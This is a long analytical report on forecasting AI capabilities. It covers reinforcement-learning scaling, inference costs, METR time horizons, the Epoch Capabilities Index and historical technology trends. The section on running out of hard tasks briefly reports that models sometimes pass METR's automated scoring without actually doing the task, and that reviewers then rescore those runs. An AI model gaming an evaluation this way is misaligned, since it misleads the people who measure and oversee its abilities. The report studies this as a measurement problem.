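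To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and used it to predict results up to 100,000. The model's later scores on the held-back problems were close to the prediction. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 45,000.

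The curve levels off at a ceiling that depends on the model, dataset and training method. A better training method can raise it. For example, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model helps too. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more, so small experiments are a risky guide unless researchers fit the whole curve.

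These predictions cover only a doubling or tripling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which every doubling adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly. Their predictions were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. The simple law cannot hold forever, since no model can solve more than 100 per cent of the problems, but most training runs stop well before scores would visibly level off. We therefore can't tell from published data how much further the method can go. By comparison, Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its successive reasoning models o1 and o3.

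### Ord's case that the new returns are poor

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord compares reinforcement learning with the other new use of compute, longer reasoning at inference. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

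The line for reinforcement learning is thus about half as steep on the logarithmic scale, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Calculating directly from the o1 scores gives a factor of about 4,300, but the o3 chart supports his figure better, since 10,000 times the compute raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. He finds a similar ratio between o1 and o3, where ten times as much reinforcement learning gave about the same gain as three times as many reasoning tokens.

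Developers could afford such poor returns because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning initially costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, so increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each further one multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025, Grok 4's reinforcement learning cost as much as its pretraining.

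Ord then estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could pay for. He calls this an educated guess, and it is much weaker than the rest of his case. He multiplies the exchange rate from OpenAI's charts by an older one between training and inference, based partly on research on board games. The estimate also covers only increases in reinforcement learning, whereas experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better on larger models.

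The remaining option, longer reasoning, has a different drawback: it makes every answer more expensive. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its best results, each answer costs about 30 times as much. Ord also thinks that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. That distinction may not matter to users if the answer is right, but it does when they need the answer quickly or need millions of answers.

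In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated what AI models cost per hour of human work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had charted the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time against the money spent on running them. Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours a human engineer would need to do it. The engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most efficient, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but they cost far more on tasks near the longest they could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half.

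A model that fails half the time would cost $700 for each hour of successful work, even if the failures wasted nobody's time. But Ord warns that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that the true prices could be several times lower. The chart also covers few models. It gives moderate evidence that the longest tasks are disproportionately expensive, but hardly any evidence of the exact price.

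### Falling prices and other replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models reason for longer, but disputes that the cost will remain a burden. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, as developers train small models to imitate large ones, make reasoning more concise and run the models on better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only three in those eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about five a year.

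Other estimates are similar. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled the prices of running benchmarks and also found that the price of reaching a given score fell rapidly, though they stress that much of the progress at the frontier came from more expensive models. Genewein and colleagues quote their result as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and cite a later estimate of 13.

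At such rates, high costs delay the use of a new ability more than they prevent it. If the $700 cost of an hour of successful work by o3 falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it drops below the $120 cost of human work after 9 to 13 months. The delay would be longer if prices fell more slowly for real work than for benchmarks. Epoch AI considers this possible because small models that imitate large ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and break down more easily elsewhere. Some abilities may also need a model above a minimum size.

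Epoch AI also objects that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as a widely used older method. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the result may not hold at OpenAI's scale, but they show that a curve from 2024 is a poor basis for a permanent estimate of how much compute a given improvement requires.

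A high price may also be worth paying. Ord himself grants in *The Scaling Paradox* that the value of AI could grow much faster than the technical measures of its quality. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* raised the same point in 2026 and doubted that a task twice as long is always worth exactly twice as much. The case for paying is clearest when people need a result only once, since a correct proof, for example, stays useful however much it cost to find. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements that came only at high cost, such as a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. High costs are harder to justify for work such as customer service, which requires cheap answers every day.

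These replies weaken Ord's claim about cost more than his claim about diminishing returns. Falling prices make existing abilities cheaper, but developers still have to multiply their compute to reach new ones, unless they find better methods. In the discussion thread, Ord expected that reinforcement learning could be scaled up tenfold about two more times, and he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He added that time horizons might not fully show the slowdown, because METR tests what models can do almost regardless of cost.

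Ord also pointed out that reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on tasks whose results someone can verify and that AI companies care enough to train for. Benchmarks favour the same kinds of task, so he thinks they represent a model's other abilities less well than they did before reasoning models. A model could improve quickly at mathematics and programming but much more slowly at judging a business plan, which no computer can mark as right or wrong.

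## Extrapolating measured abilities

A score on a single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress, even where a computer can check every answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that bad and terrible models both score zero, while good and excellent models both score 100 per cent. A benchmark can only separate the models in between, and models now pass through that range quickly. Two measures are meant to cover a longer stretch of progress. METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score.

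### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. The calculation has four steps.

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
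2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times with the same instructions, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

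The curve in the third step is logistic. If p is the chance of success and t the time a person needs, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast success falls off each time the task doubles in length. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Stringing easy tasks together doesn't lengthen the horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

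The human times are not entirely reliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29 per cent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so someone who knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. Witkin (2026) objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people was very small and biased. These are good reasons to distrust the level of the horizons, but they matter less for the trend. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change.

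### Doubling times and a working month

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main points on METR's chart. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

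From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every four to five months. Other start dates give different rates. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and thought that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described the speed-up as now confirmed, whereas the earlier hint of it had rested on six models. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results up to April, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole series.

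Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of window. The horizon must double 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours (log₂(167/12) = 3.8).

| Period behind the estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 27 months |
| 2019 to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8 times | 23 months |
| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7 times | 16 months |
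| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

If the trends continue from Opus 4.6, models would succeed at half of month-long tasks by January 2027 on the fastest trend and by spring 2028 on the slowest. The shortest window is the most relevant if reasoning models permanently changed the pace, but it also contains the fewest models, so a few lucky or unlucky measurements can change its trend a lot.

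### Running out of hard tasks

METR can locate the 50 per cent point only if a model fails some tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its horizon has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, nearly as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a working month. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

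Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Models sometimes pass the automated scoring without doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and change their scores where necessary. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how such runs were counted. At a doubling time of 89 days, that difference is more than a year of progress.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the set includes tasks that would take people far longer than METR's earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models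 such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

This provides a rough test of the earlier trends. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, seven months after Opus 4.6 came out. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would have reached 24 hours by then with a doubling time of seven months, about 37 with one of 129 days, and about 62 with one of 89 days. A working week of 40 hours is closest to the 37 hours. The interval around the starting point is too wide to rule out the other two trends, but growth has clearly not stopped. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 167 hours around April 2027.

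The new set also includes open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America, which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR also asked the models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, but both depend on judgement, and the results fit Ord's suspicion that benchmarks now overstate what the models can do.

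METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on ever longer tasks. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), is the budget at which a model and human experts would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model achieves more for the same money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the models started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times.

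### S-shaped curves through the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted such a curve to their earlier data, but its inflection point was far in the future.

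The result depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. METR fitted its straight line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. If their curve gave GPT-3.5 five minutes instead of 30 seconds, it would be wrong by a factor of ten but only by four and a half minutes. Missing GPT-5's horizon by a tenth, or about 14 minutes, would count nine times as much. The most recent models therefore largely determine the curve, and the five years of steady exponential growth before them hardly affect it.

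Their second model splits ability into two parts, which in simplified notation gives

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a model can do without reasoning at length, and the reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. Each follows its own S-shaped curve. In the fit, the base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. On this account, progress from larger models and datasets was already fading when reasoning models arrived and kept the total growing.

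Ge and colleagues also analyse a simplified version in which ability is the product of several S-shaped curves with evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate falls by a step each time one of the curves levels off. With three curves, the rate would fall from three units to two, then to one, then to zero. In METR's data, however, growth has so far sped up, with the doubling time becoming shorter. The two-part model can produce a speed-up because reasoning begins late, but its forecast then depends on whether something comparable to reasoning will follow, which Ge and colleagues say their data cannot determine.

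They are also cautious about the fit, because they judged their curves on the same 15 models they had used to fit them, and because their two-part model has more adjustable constants than METR's line. They call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Results from later models nevertheless provide a test of both curves. An S-shaped curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, which for the single curve is June 2025. The models on either side of that date were o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, with 137 minutes on the task set of the time, so the ceiling must be around four hours. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above that, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about three times the ceiling, and Astra's reported horizon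 of a working week is ten times the ceiling. Part of the excess comes from the change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours or more, but correcting for that would raise the ceiling only to about six hours.

The two-part model does a little better. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. A seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's level gives a horizon of about seven hours by then, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. At the model's inflection in June, the reasoning part had at most one doubling left and the base part had less than one, so the forecast could never exceed about 28 hours. Astra seems to have passed that too. Progress therefore did not slow when either curve forecast that it would. A curve with a later inflection would still fit, but METR warns that when an S-curve is fitted to its early stretch, small changes in the data produce wildly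 different ceilings.

### What a doubling of the horizon means

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, ask whether a tenfold increase in the horizon represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replace log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls. The curve is the same for all the AI systems and converts human time into difficulty for AI.

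They fitted it to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The conversion is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Advancing from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

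To check that the curve wasn't just following noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. Both versions of their model were more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures. The improvement comes mostly from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than the current ones.

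Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each system's general ability on the tasks without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's straight line therefore seems to show a steady rise in ability, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. This ability is measured in log-odds, the quantity on the left side of METR's formula, and it rises by about the same amount each year. The growth is exponential only when it is expressed in human time.

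Any forecast about tasks that take a month or a year therefore depends heavily on the conversion from ability to task length. METR's old task set stopped at about 30 hours, and the line need not stay straight beyond that. If month-long tasks are much harder for AI than their length suggests, horizons would grow more slowly even if ability kept rising at the same pace, but if they are mostly day-long tasks in sequence, horizons could rise very quickly.

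In some fields the conversion may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs. A horizon calculated for such work means little. Even for software, *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that once METR has assumed a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost bound to continue the trend, and that METR mainly adds models it expects to push the frontier. The first problem applies only near the top of the range, where there are few tasks, so it is another reason to trust the long trend more than the latest data point.

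### Success half the time

Few people would hand important work to a system that fails half the time. METR also reports the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, which is much shorter than the 50 per cent figure. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 27 minutes, compared with nearly five hours at 50 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025).

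Those two figures give a β of about 0.4, so when a model's horizon doubles, its success rate on tasks as long as the old horizon rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. Getting to 80 per cent takes 3.4 doublings, or more than a year at four months each. Getting to 99 per cent would take more than 11 doublings, or almost four years. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

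However, the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks a model can handle may get far better reliability than 50 per cent, but without that knowledge the user has to check everything.

METR found that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at similar rates, but data from inside AI companies suggest that this may not hold for real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often AI completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

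METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons if we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. The 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, so it doubled every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of almost two years. The 80 per cent figures are particularly uncertain because the calculation uses just two points for each month and extends the curve well below them. They suggest that models improved much more on long tasks than in their reliability on short ones.

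Naam's main objection to METR's chart, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), is this slow growth. From more detailed data he arrives at an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam argues that real work doesn't follow the same trend as the benchmarks and that the gap is widening. If real work did follow that trend, a gap of this size, about five doublings, would delay the forecasts by only a year or two.

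Some of the gap comes from how well people know the projects. A task that takes OpenAI's researchers 16 minutes might take one of METR's newcomers more than two hours, if familiarity makes as large a difference as the factor of ten that Naam mentions. The mix of tasks may also change from month to month, as researchers hand over harder work to better models. But much of the gap probably comes from the tasks themselves. Witkin quotes the differences listed in METR's own paper: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish a single mistake. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The benchmark trend is thus good evidence about well-defined software tasks, but a poor basis for estimating when AI can do a typical job unsupervised.

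### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Ho and colleagues estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using all the available scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. When one benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones extend the scale. Unlike hours, ECI points have no meaning outside the index.

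By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year up to GPT-5 and about 16 a year after it. Epoch AI's fitted trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's trend since 2023 but does not independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

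Gregory Lewis doubts that such an index can measure the speed of progress. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), he argues that benchmark scores rank models but don't show how far apart they are in ability. A small increase in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If he is right, progress could be speeding up or slowing down even while the index rises by a steady 14 points a year. The objection applies less to time horizons because an hour of work means something by itself, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that it still applies in part.

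In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a capability index that Anthropic keeps for its own models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

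The public evidence for this acceleration is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the acceleration but grants that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. Since GPT-5, the ECI frontier across all developers has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year.

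The evidence is better for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, but it may be confined to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models take without external tools, but Epoch AI says it had only about a year of earlier results for that benchmark, too few to detect a change reliably.

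## How long exponential trends have lasted

Forecasts of AI's inputs and abilities both assume that a trend will continue for several more years. Records from other technologies provide some evidence on how safe this assumption is. Researchers have hidden the later years of these records and checked how well a simple extension of the earlier trend would have predicted them.

### Cost curves across technologies

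In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for how the costs of technologies change, using 10 to 39 years of annual records for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The two most relevant here are a generalised Moore's law and Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under the generalised Moore's law, costs fall by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, they fall by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

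Moore: cost = a × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = b × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, the two formulas describe the same curve, with w = m/g.

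Past cost curves hardly help to decide whether technologies improve with time or with the amount produced, because the two can be told apart only when production stops growing exponentially, and the data contain few such cases. If AI improves with time, a fall in investment would have little effect on progress, but if it improves with the amount that companies build, progress would slow along with their spending.

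Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of K. A bad year is never made up for, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecast takes the latest cost and extends the average change of the past m years for τ more years. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

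(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend from only m years, and it grows faster. Once a forecast looks as far ahead as the record reaches back, the two are equal. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself. (The fraction in front is there because K is also an estimate.)

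To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, starting from every possible past date and looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as expected, but the squared errors were about twice what the formula predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this made the formula fit the data. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

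These results support forecasting by extending past trends. Some trends broke, but not so often or so badly that the forecasts became useless. The forecasts were still not very precise. For example, the price of solar modules fell by about 10 per cent a year over 33 years. The corrected formula's central forecast for ten years ahead is a further fall of 63 per cent, but its 95 per cent range runs from a fall of over 90 per cent to a rise of nearly 60 per cent.

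The results may also make trends in general look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which ones to drop using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test could therefore have left out technologies that improved for a few years and then stalled.

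AI compute differs from these technologies in two ways. First, it has grown much faster than any of their costs fell, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster trends are also more erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest in their data, by 57 per cent a year, with yearly shocks about as large as the trend. Second, training compute is a quantity, not a cost per unit. Based on exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond thought production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth.

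### Moore's law and the end of constant power density

Some trends have lasted only because engineers replaced the technology behind them. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. This early slowdown would cut growth over ten years from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) traces the growth in transistor numbers in actual processors from 1971 to 2024.

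For three decades, transistors also used less power as they shrank. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM found in the early 1970s that each new generation of transistors took up half the area and used half the power of the one before. A chip could therefore hold twice as many without using more power or getting hotter, and it could also run faster.

This second trend, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005. As *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains, transistors leak some current and need a minimum voltage to switch, and neither shrinks in proportion to the transistor's size. Each square millimetre of chip therefore gave off more heat, and clock speeds stopped rising at around 4 billion cycles per second. Intel cancelled two planned processors in 2004.

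The number of transistors kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Programmers then had to divide their programs into parts that could run at the same time. In *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the US National Research Council described the change as the end of exponential growth in the performance of single processors. A forecast made in 2000 by extending the existing trend would have been right for decades about transistors but wrong within five years about clock speed. Deep learning suited the new chips because its calculations are easy to divide among many processors.

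Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that even transistor density grew less smoothly than it seems. They took the densest chip of each year from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013 and described the growth as six S-shaped waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. They link the waves to new techniques, such as etching finer patterns with deep-ultraviolet lasers. Six waves need 18 adjustable constants, which makes a close fit easier to get, but the waves still did better than an exponential on a statistical test that penalised extra constants.

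If Moore's law advanced in waves separated by flat stretches, an observer in one of those stretches could easily have concluded that it was over. But the next wave was not guaranteed. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that the world airspeed record also rose through several generations of engine. It stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no government or company had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

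### The 2018 forecast for AI compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. It had risen 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system DeepMind presented in October 2017. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years", but warned that past trends alone were not enough to predict how long it would last.

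AlphaGo Zero took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If the trend had continued, training compute would have doubled 27 more times in the 93 months between the releases of AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, reaching about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the projection is too high by a factor of 34,000. The trend would have reached Grok 4's level in the spring of 2021.

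Most of the gap opened early. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a forum post, counted about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 but less than one between 2018 and 2021. Its figures are rough. Estimates in the post and its comments for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, ranged from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the highest would have put growth roughly on trend. GPT-3 fits the post's main conclusion, however. It took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, only about three times AlphaGo Zero's total, while the trend implied a factor of several hundred.

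Growth then resumed. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs multiplied by a little over 4 each year. In hindsight, AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. A steady trend from AlexNet to Grok 4, growing about fivefold a year, would have reached only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by October 2017, roughly a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used. It would have reached 10^23 FLOP in the first half of 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared. The apparent halt was largely the time other systems took to catch up. OpenAI was right that growth would continue but badly wrong about the rate, which determines a forecast several years ahead.

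An error of this size was not especially unlikely. Farmer and Lafond found a link between the speed of a trend and the size of its yearly shocks. AI compute lies far outside their data, but if the link held there too, a forecast nearly eight years ahead, based on five years of growth, would have a typical error somewhere between a factor of 250 and 50,000.

A simple cost calculation would also have shown that the trend could not last long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away" because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But if compute grows tenfold a year and computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, spending grows 7.7-fold a year and rises from $5 million to $1 trillion in six years.

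Ryan Carey, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more careful calculation of this kind. According to *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, he found that even a company the size of Google or Amazon could not pay for growth at the 2018 rate for more than about another two and a half years. The rapid growth had already stopped, so his limit held as an upper bound, and he got this right because he considered how the growth was funded.

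### Rapid growth as evidence of difficulty

OpenAI had presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, drew the opposite lesson from the same data. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each increase must have achieved less than they thought, and that such growth would be harder to sustain. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, and the results by then to be disappointing.

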